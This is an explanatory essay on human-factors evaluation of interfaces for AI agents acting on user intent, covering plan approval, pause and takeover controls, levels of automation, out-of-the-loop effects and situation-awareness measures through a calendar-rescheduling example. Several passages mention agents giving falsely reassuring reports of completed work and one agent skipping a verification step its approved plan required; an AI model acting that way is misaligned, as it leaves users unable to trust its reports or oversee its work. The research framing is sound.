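# Human-factors evaluation of interfaces through which AI agents act on user intent

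## AI agents that act for a user, and the fields that test such interfaces

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a user's goal by using tools to take actions, such as editing files, sending messages or operating a website. A computer-use agent does this through ordinary software by reading the screen, moving the pointer and typing. The user states a goal in everyday language, then mostly reads the agent's output and approves, interrupts or corrects its actions.

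Human factors is the study of how people perform with equipment and systems, and engineers use it to design and test them. Much of the field developed around cockpits and industrial control rooms, where a machine can work as its designers intended while the person operating it misunderstands what it is doing. A human-factors evaluation of an AI agent therefore tests whether the user can still tell what the agent is doing and change it.

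### One request, from words to report

Suppose a user gives a computer-use agent access to a calendar and an email account and types, "Move Thursday's client review to next week and tell everyone." The calendar shows an internal rehearsal at 9:00 on Thursday and the review at 10:00. The review invitation lists three colleagues and two people at the client's firm. The agent now has to interpret the request, propose what to do, get permission, execute the plan and report the result.

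Interpretation means working out the user's intent: the goal, the limits on how to reach it and the authority that comes with the request. The sentence gives no day or hour, does not mention the rehearsal, and does not make clear whether "everyone" includes the client. Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) count missing details of this kind as one form of ambiguity in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, alongside users' own mistakes and phrases that fit several things on the screen. An agent could pick the rehearsal by mistake, or pick the right meeting but shift every future repeat of it.

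Next the agent proposes a plan. The user can check "Move the 10:00 review to Tuesday at 10:00 and email the five people invited", but "Reschedule meeting and notify attendees" could describe the same plan and gives the user almost nothing to check. A sensible plan can also depend on facts the agent has not seen, such as appointments in the client's own diary. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that do office and software work, points out that some dependencies involve objects the interface does not show.

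The agent then asks the user for permission to act. A prompt that reads "Send email?" without listing the recipients leaves out information the user needs to decide. Users may read even a good prompt carelessly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.

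Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that, during execution, an error in screen coordinates becomes a misclick, and something the agent has checked can change in the short delay before it acts. For example, a colleague might book Tuesday at 10:00 during that delay. The agent might also finish only half the job, moving the meeting but never sending the emails.

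The agent's report comes last. It can be wrong even if every earlier step went well, or reassuring when a step failed. For example, "Moved, and everyone notified" is false if one email bounced. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a check that does not rely on the agent's plan or its screens. A separate verifier takes a fresh reading of the application and tests whether the target state holds and whether the facts the user wanted protected are unchanged. Here, it would check that the review is on Tuesday at 10:00 and that nothing else in the calendar has changed.

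Early errors are harder to detect. If the agent settles on the rehearsal at the start when the user meant a different meeting, it can still make a coherent plan, click the control it intended to and report its actions accurately. Rereading the calendar helps only if someone has specified which meeting is the right one.

### What the user gets to see and press

Current agents offer a fairly stable set of interface elements for these stages, starting with an editable plan. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes a browser agent that shows its plan with two buttons, "Approve plan" and "Make changes". After approval, the agent works independently within the plan, but it asks again before sensitive steps such as downloading a file and needs permission to depart from the plan. *Plover* (2026), a research prototype, goes further by making the plan a shared workspace, with a short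 summary of what the agent has inferred about the user's intent and a label showing whether the plan is a draft, a proposal or locked.

Most interfaces show the agent's actions while it works. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agentic systems and found step-by-step records of reasoning, plans and actions, called traces, beside the chat, beside the cursor or next to the thing the agent was changing. Too little detail in a trace undermines oversight and too much overwhelms the reader, so Plover's activity feed condenses clicking, typing and scrolling into short descriptions of purpose.

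Permission prompts interrupt an agent's work at chosen points. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the agent should ask before actions that are hard to undo or that create a financial, legal or other real commitment, and it tells users to check the recipient, the date and the proposed action before they confirm. Other products ask for permission by application. Anthropic's *Computer use safety* says the company's desktop agent asks before it opens each program and has no sandbox, a sealed-off area that would separate it from the user's own software.

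Pausing stops the agent, while takeover lets the user do the task directly, for instance by giving back control of the browser. OpenAI promised both in *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, its launch statement of July 2025. Spur, a software vendor, reports that ChatGPT Work replaced that product's agent mode on July 9, 2026. Both terms remain standard in the research. Feng and colleagues add that the value of these controls depends on what happens to an action already under way, which the system might abort at once or finish first.

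The last two features are undo and a final summary. Liang and colleagues reviewed eleven computer-use agents and interviewed eight practitioners. They list reverting to an earlier step among the ways a user can intervene, and a statement of success or failure at the end among the ways an agent can communicate its status. Undo can move the calendar entry back to Thursday, but it cannot change the fact that the client has read the email.

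### What three older fields bring

Aviation researchers test automation by varying it while crews fly a simulator. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) had twelve professional pilots track, monitor and deal with targets in a simulated flight. Targeting had no automation, partial automation in which the computer located and identified the target, or full automation in which it also released the weapon without pilot input. Because tracking and monitoring stayed manual throughout, a change in how pilots did either one points to an effect of automating the targeting. An evaluator of the calendar agent could copy this design by giving users a second task to do while the agent runs.

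Researchers in process control study how operators supervise equipment that runs mostly automatically, as in chemical plants and power stations. They record the state of the plant as well as the operator's behaviour. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) summarises studies that compared operators making a step change in a process. Experienced operators brought the output smoothly to its new level with few actions, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target.

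Human-computer interaction studies whether people can express a goal to a computer and read the result. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, one of the field's methods, a hidden researcher plays the part of the machine. Liang and colleagues used this method with 20 users of computer-use agents, who gave a mock agent six holiday-rental and online-shopping tasks in 90-minute sessions. The researchers built ambiguity, errors and high-risk moments into the tasks. A hidden human can produce these situations on demand, which a real agent will not do reliably, but may fail in less strange ways than software does.

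The fields test different kinds of users. A pilot or plant operator has years of training and a duty to monitor the system, whereas the user of a calendar agent may have neither and probably wanted the agent in order to focus on other things.

### Supervisory control, and how much the machine does

Engineers called this arrangement supervisory control long before language models existed. A computer with its own sensors and means of acting runs a task for limited periods, while a person plans the work, gives instructions, monitors progress and steps in when necessary. The idea developed around remotely operated machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms at different degrees of automation.

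In the late 1970s, an operator could teach an experimental arm at MIT to take a nut off a bolt by recording positions and adding commands to grip, turn and pull. The computer then repeated the sequence when the operator pressed a button, and a stop button halted it. The operator could also take over by pulling on a control arm, but the control arm and the remote arm might no longer be in matching positions, and the system had to resolve the mismatch before manual work could resume. A user who takes the browser back from an agent halfway through a form has a similar problem, but the mismatch is between the form's actual state and what the user believes it to be.

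Sheridan and Verplank's report is best known for its scale of ten levels of automation. The table paraphrases the widely cited later form of the scale and shows the calendar agent at each level.

| Level | What the computer does | The calendar agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The user moves the meeting and writes the emails |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | It lists every free slot next week |
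| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows three slots that suit the colleagues |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It suggests Tuesday at 10:00 and leaves the change to the user |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | It moves the meeting after a click on "Approve" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It moves the meeting in one minute unless the user objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It moves the meeting, sends the emails and posts a summary |
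| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The summary appears only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to | It reports only what its own rules mark as important |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | It rearranges the diary and accepts no instruction |

Real products span several levels. Claude for Chrome is at level 5 when the user approves a plan and closer to level 7 for the routine steps that follow. Anthropic's *Use Cowork safely* describes an automatic-approval mode in which the model screens each action before it runs, but the user must still click before a file is permanently deleted. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, which uses a different scale, gave the product a range of levels because it could ask for feedback and, in some cases, continue without an answer. Small design choices can move an agent several levels.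 For example, *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of public templates for the automation tool n8n, separates workflows in which a model drafts an email from those in which it sends one.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses part of this difficulty by dividing the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The calendar agent opens the diary and mailbox (acquisition), works out which entry is the review and who "everyone" is (analysis), selects Tuesday (decision), and clicks and types (action). With plan approval switched on, acquisition and analysis are almost fully automatic, the agent waits for the user to approve its decision, and action is automatic after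 that.

A lone approval button is weak because it sits at the decision stage. A user who approves "Tuesday at 10:00" has checked the slot but may not be able to see that the agent earlier misunderstood which meeting they meant.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study process control, agree with David Kaber that models of types and levels of automation built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can fail to match real-life observations. The levels and stages are good for describing what an agent does, but less reliable for predicting how its user will perform.

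### Out of the loop

Bainbridge's paper explains why supervising automation is hard. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Automation makes both jobs harder. Manual skill fades without use, so a once-expert operator may have only a beginner's skill when taking over, just when the process is behaving abnormally and requires more skill than usual.

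Operators also lose knowledge of the current situation. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over at once has no time for this and acts on minimal information. Watching more closely doesn't solve the problem, since even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. And if the computer has the job because it decides better and faster than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

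Researchers describe people as "out of the loop" when, after supervising automation, they are slow to notice a failure or to take over. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, tested the effect by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, and then making it fail. Low situation awareness, roughly a person's grasp of what is happening and what comes next, went with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of control people kept greatly affected how much situation awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, because people understand an answer better when they work it out themselves than when they watch a system produce it.

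This carries over only in part to someone's diary. Moving one meeting takes a minute or two, well short of the half-hour limit, and the user knows the client better than any plant operator knows a new fault. Pausing also does little harm, because a calendar, unlike an aircraft, does not keep moving. But longer background jobs bring back the earlier conditions. *Sidekick* (2026) reports from its preliminary studies that text feedback demanded sustained attention from people following computer-use agents and showed them little of the agents' past actions on the screen. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the out-of-the-loop problem already applies to agents, citing among other things experienced developers who treat a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, but theirs is a position paper and describes the evidence on agents as emerging. The mechanism is plausible and has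 decades of support in other fields, but the size of its effect in everyday agent use is much less certain.

An agent's speed may matter more than its user's boredom. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes people "on the loop", who oversee operations that are too fast or too numerous to manage by hand. Nobody expects them to step in before an error occurs, though they may be able to switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards. An agent that sends five emails in two seconds puts its user in that position, even if the interface has a pause button.

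### Three questions that evaluations run together

Whether the agent works, whether users like the interface, and whether a person using the agent performs safely are separate questions, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

Benchmarks test whether the agent works. WebVoyager, which *Work Agents* cites as an example, evaluates whole sequences of operations on websites, because an agent can get single clicks right and still not complete the task. Chen and colleagues object that task success alone is no longer an adequate measure of reliability once an agent has real permissions. An agent could put the review in the right slot and still read mail it didn't need to open.

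Ratings and interviews can show whether users like an interface, including whether they find a plan confusing or a prompt tiresome. This matters because people will not make much use of a tool they dislike. But ratings and interviews are poor evidence of safety. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which users preferred and trusted chatbots that agreed with them too readily, and an agent that never interrupts may please its users for much the same reason.

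To learn whether a person and an agent perform safely together, evaluators have to watch people use the agent when it is wrong. Suppose one agent handles 95 of 100 requests correctly and its users catch one of the five errors, leaving four. Another handles 90 correctly, but its interface helps users catch eight of the ten errors, leaving two. The first would score higher on a benchmark that tests the agent alone, but the second would be better for a client who receives the agent's emails, provided that the errors are equally serious and catching more of them is worth the extra checking.

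The benefit of intervention also depends on who catches the agent's errors. In Plover's evaluation, the first author stepped in on 26 tasks that the agent had failed on its own and improved 23 of them. *Task-State Governance* notes that Plover presents this as an upper bound on what intervention can recover, because the first author was an expert on the system and ordinary users might recover far less.

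Studies with ordinary participants come closer, though each covers only part of the problem. In Sidekick's experiment, 30 people multitasked with computer-use agents and did significantly better with its mix of ambient signals, visual summaries and speech than with text feedback in a chat or an ambient display. The experiment measured joint performance, which does not by itself give the share of harmful errors that users would stop. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tests only the checking. Participants receive a task, the agent's finished answer and its trace with screenshots, and have five minutes to verify the answer. The study can compare ways of displaying a trace, but because the agent cannot act during the test, it cannot show whether a user would have pressed pause in time.

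## Whether the system has understood what the user wants

In that checking study, the researchers wrote the tasks, so every participant started from the same statement of what the agent should deliver. People who use an agent for their own work have only their own idea of a good result, and they type only part of it. An evaluator therefore has to find out what they wanted before judging whether the agent understood it.

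### What counts as intent

In the calendar request, the user's goal is a client review next week that everyone knows about. The constraints include leaving the rehearsal alone, moving only one meeting in the series, and finding an hour when the three colleagues can attend. The agent has authority to edit the calendar and email colleagues, and possibly to write to the client in the user's name. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Meta for what agents should be able to do, makes similar distinctions. It calls for agents to clarify the goal, context and constraints whenever doubt could change the outcome, and to act within the permissions the user has granted.

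Even a complete instruction, taken literally, is a poor guide to what the user wants. Liang and colleagues distinguish commands that name a control, such as "Click the back button", from requests that name a purpose, such as "I want to go back to the last page". In an app where the back button closes the window, an agent can follow the command exactly and still not return the user to the last page.

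Some preferences don't exist yet when the user types the request. Someone who sees "Tuesday at 10:00" in a plan may realise only then that an afternoon would be better. *Human Computer Communication Framework*, a document from Harvard's Glassman Lab, says that people can even gain new insight into their intent while putting it into words, before the system has responded. An evaluator who counts the switch to the afternoon as a misunderstanding faults the agent for missing a preference the user didn't have when making the request.

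*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) is about helping users understand the agent, and it uses "intent" to mean what the agent reveals about its own purpose and next actions. An agent can reveal these clearly and still have misunderstood the user.

### From choosing commands to stating an outcome

Much of the vocabulary for mismatches between people and software comes from the psychologist Donald Norman, whose *Cognitive Engineering* (1986) described a gulf of execution and a gulf of evaluation. *User Experience Design* (Hansberry, 2023) summarises the gulf of execution for students as the difference between what users intend and what the system allows them to do. The gulf of evaluation occurs when users cannot interpret what the system has produced.

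*The Interaction*, a teaching extract, lists the seven stages of an interaction in Norman's model. The user establishes a goal, forms an intention, specifies actions, executes them, perceives the state of the system, interprets it and evaluates it against the goal. Someone who moves the review by hand goes through these stages several times in a minute. They click the 10:00 entry, read its title and drag it to Tuesday. If the meeting repeats, a typical calendar then opens a dialog box where they choose whether to change this event or all the later ones. This minor nuisance makes the user settle a constraint they may never have thought about, whereas a text box that accepts any request has no equivalent step.

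With an agent, the user states the result they want and later judges it, while the agent specifies and executes the actions. In *Intent by Discovery*, the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen describes this as a change in the user's role from operator to supervisor. The gulf of execution becomes much narrower for anyone who doesn't know the menus.

Describing the desired result is also difficult. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023) divides this difficulty into a capability gap (not knowing what the model can do), an instruction gap (not knowing how to say what is needed) and an intentionality gap (not knowing what to expect or how to judge it). The calendar user may not know whether the agent can see colleagues' diaries, how much detail to give, or what a properly finished job would look like.

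Evaluation also gets harder because users get feedback after several choices instead of after each one. A person who selects the wrong meeting with a pointer can see its title there, while an agent's user sees a plan or a changed calendar and has to work backwards to find the wrong choice.

### Inspecting the interface without users

Human-computer interaction has methods for finding such problems before anyone uses the product. One is the cognitive walkthrough, which tests whether a newcomer could work out what to do from the interface alone. In the version that Wharton, Rieman, Lewis and Polson published in 1994, the evaluator writes down the correct actions for a task and asks four questions about each action.

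Suppose the agent picks the rehearsal when the user meant the review, and shows the plan "Reschedule meeting and notify attendees". The correct action is for the user to press "Make changes" and name the review.

1. Will the user try to achieve the right effect? Probably not. The user has one meeting in mind, and the word "meeting" fits it, so nothing prompts them to check which one the agent chose.
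2. Will the user notice that the correct action is available? Yes, if "Make changes" sits next to "Approve plan".
3. Will the user connect that action with the effect they want? Perhaps not, since the label could mean changing the plan or changing the calendar. In a six-person test of an early version of *Plover*, a participant mistook a panel showing a proposed plan for additions to the current one.
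4. After the action, will the user see progress? Only if the new plan names the 10:00 review. If it still reads "Reschedule meeting", the user cannot tell whether the correction worked.

Adding the meeting's title and time to the plan may be an easy way to fix the problem at question 1. But the evaluator had to make up the agent's mistake, so the walkthrough can show that users would probably miss the rehearsal error, but not how often the agent would make it. A walkthrough also assumes a fixed sequence of screens, and an agent may word its plan differently on the next run.

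Heuristic evaluation covers more of an interface in less detail. A few evaluators separately compare the interface with a list of principles, such as keeping the system's status visible and preventing errors, and pool the problems they find. When Nielsen and Rolf Molich tested the method in 1990, individual evaluators found only 20% to 51% of the known usability problems, but the pooled findings of three to five people did rather well. Evaluators could spot the vague plan and a missing undo button, but not that the agent had chosen the wrong meeting, because that depends on what a particular user wanted.

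*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), by Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft, lists 18 guidelines for AI products, which 49 design practitioners tried out on 20 existing products. Several concern intent. A product should make clear what it can do and how well, make correction easy, and either ask or do less when it is unsure of the user's goal. A checklist like this is good for showing that a feature is missing, but much weaker for showing whether the feature helps. For example, an evaluator could tick off "asks clarifying questions" for an agent that asks which colour to give a calendar entry but never asks which meeting to move.

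### Watching people try

In a think-aloud test, participants say what they are thinking as they work. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, ran one with 31 people who had never used an agent. Each participant used either Manus or Operator, an early OpenAI agent, and had 20 minutes for each of two tasks. The three possible tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making a slide deck and working out how to spend $2,000 on personal development. The interviewer periodically asked what participants thought was happening and what they expected next.

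Most people managed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple, and most liked the products. On the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, Operator averaged 88.8 for holiday planning and 69.8 for slides, while Manus averaged 78.0 for holiday planning and 90.6 for slides. These averages are rough because each comes from only 9 to 13 people, but the differences between tasks are a reason not to give an agent a single usability score.

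Participants' comments during the tasks were less favourable. Many did not know how much to put in a prompt and worried that a bad one would make the agent do a lot of unwanted work. Shome and colleagues call this behaviour "prompt gambling". Some split the task into steps and typed only the first, which the agent then treated as the whole job. When Operator asked people to press "Take Over" to sign in to Google Slides, at least one thought they were being asked to make the slides themselves. Another participant complained, "It thinks I'm an expert at bats," after asking for a talk about bats and receiving a series of photographs with hardly any text.

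The bat slides are a clear case of misunderstood intent. The agent got the topic and format right but misjudged how much the speaker knew, which the request had not mentioned. Shome and colleagues list such assumptions under one of five barriers, a failure to accommodate different ways of working together. The other four are a mismatch with users' mental models, presumed trust, too much communication, and agents' poor recognition of their own limits. The study had no comparison group using a chatbot or working by hand, so it cannot show how much of the trouble is specific to agents. Some of the findings are also dated. Fourteen participants met an operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot, and OpenAI has since replaced Operator. But an agent that operates websites more reliably still cannot tell how much a speaker knows about bats unless it asks or already has information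 about that person.

Think-aloud tests reveal an agent's mistaken assumptions only when participants notice them. A participant who hasn't noticed that the agent wrongly chose the rehearsal won't mention it, so an evaluator can't tell from the comments whether the agent chose correctly.

A Wizard-of-Oz study avoids that problem, because the researchers know which misunderstandings they planted. Liang and colleagues used one partly to check a list of 21 design considerations for computer-use agents, including ambiguous requests, what the agent knows about the user, and whether the user has a definite goal or is still exploring. They coded 612 quotations from the 20 participants and needed no new categories. A second researcher rechecked 103 of the quotations and initially disagreed with 19 of the codes, but after discussion the two changed only one. This is decent evidence that the list covers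 what users bring up on rental and shopping tasks. The study cannot show how often agents misunderstand users, because the researchers planted the ambiguities.

A human wizard may also understand users better than a real model would. In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025), the wizard was an author with a background in mechanical engineering, who had some freedom in playing the agent and watched for hesitation and hedging in designers' speech. This is a good way to discover when designers would welcome a question from an agent, but it is weak evidence that a real model would notice the hesitation.

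### Counting what the agent understood

To measure understanding, an evaluator needs a record of the user's intent that does not come from the agent. Users can privately write down what they want and what must not happen before they type the request, or the evaluator can assign the task with a list of constraints. If the list for the calendar task has eight constraints and the agent's plan satisfies six, the agent has captured 75% of them, although the two it missed may matter more than the other six. The other measures in the table come from the session itself.

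| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints captured | Share of the listed constraints that the plan respects | Users leave off the list what they take for granted |
| Wrong assumptions noticed before action | Share of false assumptions, planted or natural, that the user points out before approving | Planted ones may be easier to spot than natural ones |
| Plan edits | Changes before approval, sorted into corrections, new wishes and rewording | No edits can mean a good plan or an unread one |
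| Clarifying questions | Questions asked, questions answered, and answers that changed the plan | The agent may ask about things that don't matter to the user |
| Repairs | Corrections the user requests after the agent has acted | Users may give up, or fix the result by hand |

In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) gave 24 spreadsheet users two versions of an agent for Microsoft Excel. "Act Mode" began work at once, while "Plan Mode" asked clarifying questions and then showed a plan of up to seven steps. The tasks were open-ended, such as making a personal budget or choosing a film from a large dataset. The researchers classified each requirement that a user expressed by what had prompted it.

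In Plan Mode, users expressed an average of 4.1 requirements when answering questions, only 0.7 after seeing the plan, and another 1.3 after the agent had edited the spreadsheet. In Act Mode, they expressed 3.1 after the agent's edits. So most of the benefit of Plan Mode came from the questions, of which users answered 88 out of 99. Fourteen of the 24 users never changed the first plan they saw.

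But the total number of new requirements was almost identical, at 6.5 in Plan Mode and 6.4 in Act Mode, and the finished spreadsheets had similar features. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the agent may have asked about things users would have raised later anyway, or that it would have done without being told. On this evidence, the questions gave the agent information earlier but didn't improve its understanding by the end. This hardly matters for a household budget, which the user can keep revising, but it matters much more when the next step is an email to a client.

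The counts leave out wishes that users never expressed. They are also a poorer measure for people who find out what they want by looking at a draft. Nine participants asked for changes to finished work in both modes, and they were more neutral about Plan Mode than the others were. One participant preferred Act Mode because "You can just change your mind on the fly."

### Calling a named plan

Before language models, some human-factors researchers tried to make delegation clear by giving people and machines a shared set of plans. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed this in 2007 in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*. Their model was a sports team's playbook, which lets a coach call a play by name because the players already know what it involves. Miller and Parasuraman's prototype planned missions for uninhabited aircraft. An operator could call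 a play and let the automation work out the details, or specify some of them personally. The operator and the automation used the same hierarchy of tasks and subtasks, so an instruction at any level had an agreed meaning.

A "reschedule" play for the calendar would have named slots for the meeting, whether to move this event or the whole series, the range of dates, the people to notify, and whether messages may go outside the company. An empty slot is easier to notice than a missing phrase. The play does what the old dialog box did and gives the evaluator a ready-made list of constraints.

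The drawback is that someone has to write the plays and users have to learn them. That work is easier to justify for a mission planner with trained operators and a limited set of missions than for a general assistant. A play also has no slot for a condition like "unless the client sounds annoyed, in which case leave it on Thursday", which is easy to type. D'Oro and colleagues rank how flexibly people can instruct an agent, and they put requests in open-ended language two tiers above a fixed set of options. Their ranking measures the range of requests a user can make, so a fixed set of options may still convey a routine request more accurately.

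An agent could combine the two approaches by accepting an ordinary sentence, filling in the slots it can, and showing the rest as blanks or marked guesses. Users could still accept a wrong guess without reading it, but it would at least be on the screen.

### Whether approving a plan confirms intent

Products that show a plan before acting rely on the idea that a user who approves it has confirmed what they want. Consider this plan for the calendar request:

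1. Move Thursday's 10:00 client review, this event only, to Tuesday at 10:00, when all three colleagues are free.
2. Email the three colleagues and two client contacts with the new time.

The plan names the right meeting, leaves the series alone and lists the recipients, so it avoids every fault the walkthrough found. But the agent has assumed that anyone with a blank space in their diary is free, and one colleague doesn't work on Tuesdays. The user may well know this, but nothing in the plan reminds them of it, because the agent states "free" as a fact. By approving the plan, the user confirms the meeting, the time and the recipients without a real opportunity to confirm the assumption about blank diaries.

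*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review on a larger scale, with 248 people working with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation, including paying off a credit card, booking flights and setting an alarm. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, while others had to accept it as it was. Separately, some could approve or correct each action, while others watched the agent run. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted this judgment as accurate when a participant trusted a plan that experts had given full marks or distrusted one that had received less.

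Taking part in planning did not make trust more accurate. Trust was accurate 50% or 51% of the time in all four groups. Because people trusted nearly everything, the rate was 75% to 97% for the three tasks that began with a correct plan and 3% to 27% for the three that began with a flawed one. According to He and colleagues, people probably trusted the flawed plans because they looked plausible, with a clear structure that covered most of what the task required.

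The scoring of the plans is harsh in places. The credit card plan fell short of full marks, yet the agent got the right result 78% of the time when it ran without human involvement, so people who trusted that plan were often right about the outcome. The currency task is clearer evidence of misplaced trust. It required two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it dropped a transaction every time in the groups that couldn't edit the plan. Between 80% and 89% of the people in those groups trusted the plan. The tutorial had explained the one-action limit, but the plan looked fine to anyone who wasn't thinking about it. Letting people edit the plan raised the success rate only to between 10% and 13%.

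Editing could also do harm. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and the plans got slightly worse on average. The alarm task started with a correct plan. When the agent ran without step-by-step approval, it succeeded 95% of the time with that plan and 75% of the time when people could edit it. Many edits therefore don't prove that the agent understands the user better.

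Two features of the study limit what it can show about intent. The agent ran on GPT-3.5. Current models write much better plans, and people may read less carefully when most plans are good. The participants were also paid to do tasks that someone else had written, so they were looking for defects rather than comparing a plan with their own wishes. People may be better at judging plans for their own diary.

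For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners who review plans at work. Six of them skimmed plans, limited their reading time or just let them through. Participants often checked whether the agent had understood the request but not whether its plan would work. One described a plan that was impossible because of a network constraint recorded deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head".

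Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a tool meant to make such premises visible. It makes a coding agent list its important assumptions and label each one as seen in the code, taken from a named source, due for a later check or unsupported. The plan also lists the sources the agent could not reach. In the calendar example, the agent would list an assumption such as "Assumes that blank diary time means available; working days not checked", and a user who knows the colleague's hours could object immediately.

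One study compared Waypoint with the ordinary plan modes of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Sixteen developers each planned one software feature with Waypoint and one with an ordinary plan mode. With Waypoint they made 15 requests that corrected or added required behaviour, against 7 with the ordinary modes, and 20 requests for tests or evidence, against 6. They also felt better able to judge the plan's assumptions. Review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with the ordinary modes. Scores on a quiz about the code and the plan did not differ significantly, but the quiz had only three questions and could easily have missed a real gain in understanding. The study also did not measure how many false assumptions the developers caught, which is what a designer would most want to know.

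An agent can also fail to follow an approved plan that correctly captures what the user wants. Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans and tracked 51 requests that developers had added during review. The agents fulfilled 31 of 33 requests in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the others, though the two sets differed in the kinds of request they contained. One developer had asked for the plan to include the original feature request word for word, so that the agent could check its work against every requirement at the end. The accepted plan included that check, but the agent finished without running it.

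## Situation awareness and how it is measured

An agent can skip part of a plan that the user has read and approved, so the user also needs situation awareness while the agent works. Human-factors researchers measure it in several ways that often give conflicting results, and some doubt that the concept explains anything.

### Perception, comprehension and projection

Most researchers start from the definition in Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), which has three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant things "within a volume of time and space". Comprehension is understanding what they mean. Projection is anticipating their state in the near future.

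Suppose the calendar agent has moved the client review and sent three of its five emails. An evaluator could test each level with one question:

- **Perception:** What time does the calendar now show for the review?
- **Comprehension:** Who has not yet heard about the new time?
- **Projection:** If you do nothing, what will the agent do next?

A user can read the first answer off the screen. For the second, they have to compare the invitation list with the emails already sent, and for the third, they need some idea of the agent's plan and how it usually behaves.

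Separate scores for the levels help a designer decide what to fix. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, suggest that a display could add alerts when perception is poor, pull information together when comprehension is poor, and show forecasts when projection is poor. (Their co-author is Tristan Endsley. Mica Endsley wrote the 1995 definition.)

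An AI system adds to what a person needs to be aware of. The National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022) proposes that research should cover the system's goals, the state of its tasks, whether its data are valid, how confident it is, and what it is about to do. The calendar user might know exactly when the review is now scheduled but not know that the agent worked from a diary that hadn't synchronised since Monday.

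### Attention, knowledge, confidence and performance

Awareness is easy to confuse with things that are simpler to record, such as attention. An eye tracker can show that a user looked at the recipient line for two seconds, but not whether they noticed that the client's address was missing. For the same reason, a transparent interface, meaning one that shows what the agent is doing and why, may still leave its user unaware.

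Situation awareness also differs from general knowledge. Someone may know that moving a repeating event can move the whole series, but situation awareness means knowing whether that has just happened. The National Academies similarly distinguish mental models, which are fairly stable, from a picture of the current situation, which needs constant updating.

People can also feel sure when they are wrong, so confidence is a poor measure of awareness. A user who wrongly thinks all five emails have gone out feels as certain as one who has counted them.

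Awareness and performance are especially weakly related when a machine does most of the work. If the agent does everything correctly, a user who paid no attention gets the same result as one who followed every step. Another user might realise that the agent is about to email the wrong client but fail to find the pause button in time. Evaluators therefore cannot infer from a success rate how much users knew.

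### SAGAT: stop the simulation and ask

The best-known measure is Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), from 1988. The evaluator stops a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks factual questions.

The preparation begins with a goal-directed task analysis. The evaluator identifies the job's goals, the decisions each goal requires and what a person must know to make those decisions, usually by interviewing experienced people. In the calendar task, one goal is for everyone to turn up at the right time. That goal requires deciding whether anyone needs a phone call, so the user must know who has been slow to reply and whose email has bounced.

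The evaluator then turns these requirements into a bank of questions. Smith and colleagues wrote 91 questions for a NASA simulation in which people without pilot training do four jobs at once. Participants watched dials and warning lights, took over steering when an autopilot failed, changed radio frequencies on request and moved fuel between tanks. A perception question might be whether a certain pump was on. A comprehension question might be whether the fuel in a tank was rising, which depends on several pumps, and a projection question might be whether the tank would pass its limit in the next 30 seconds.

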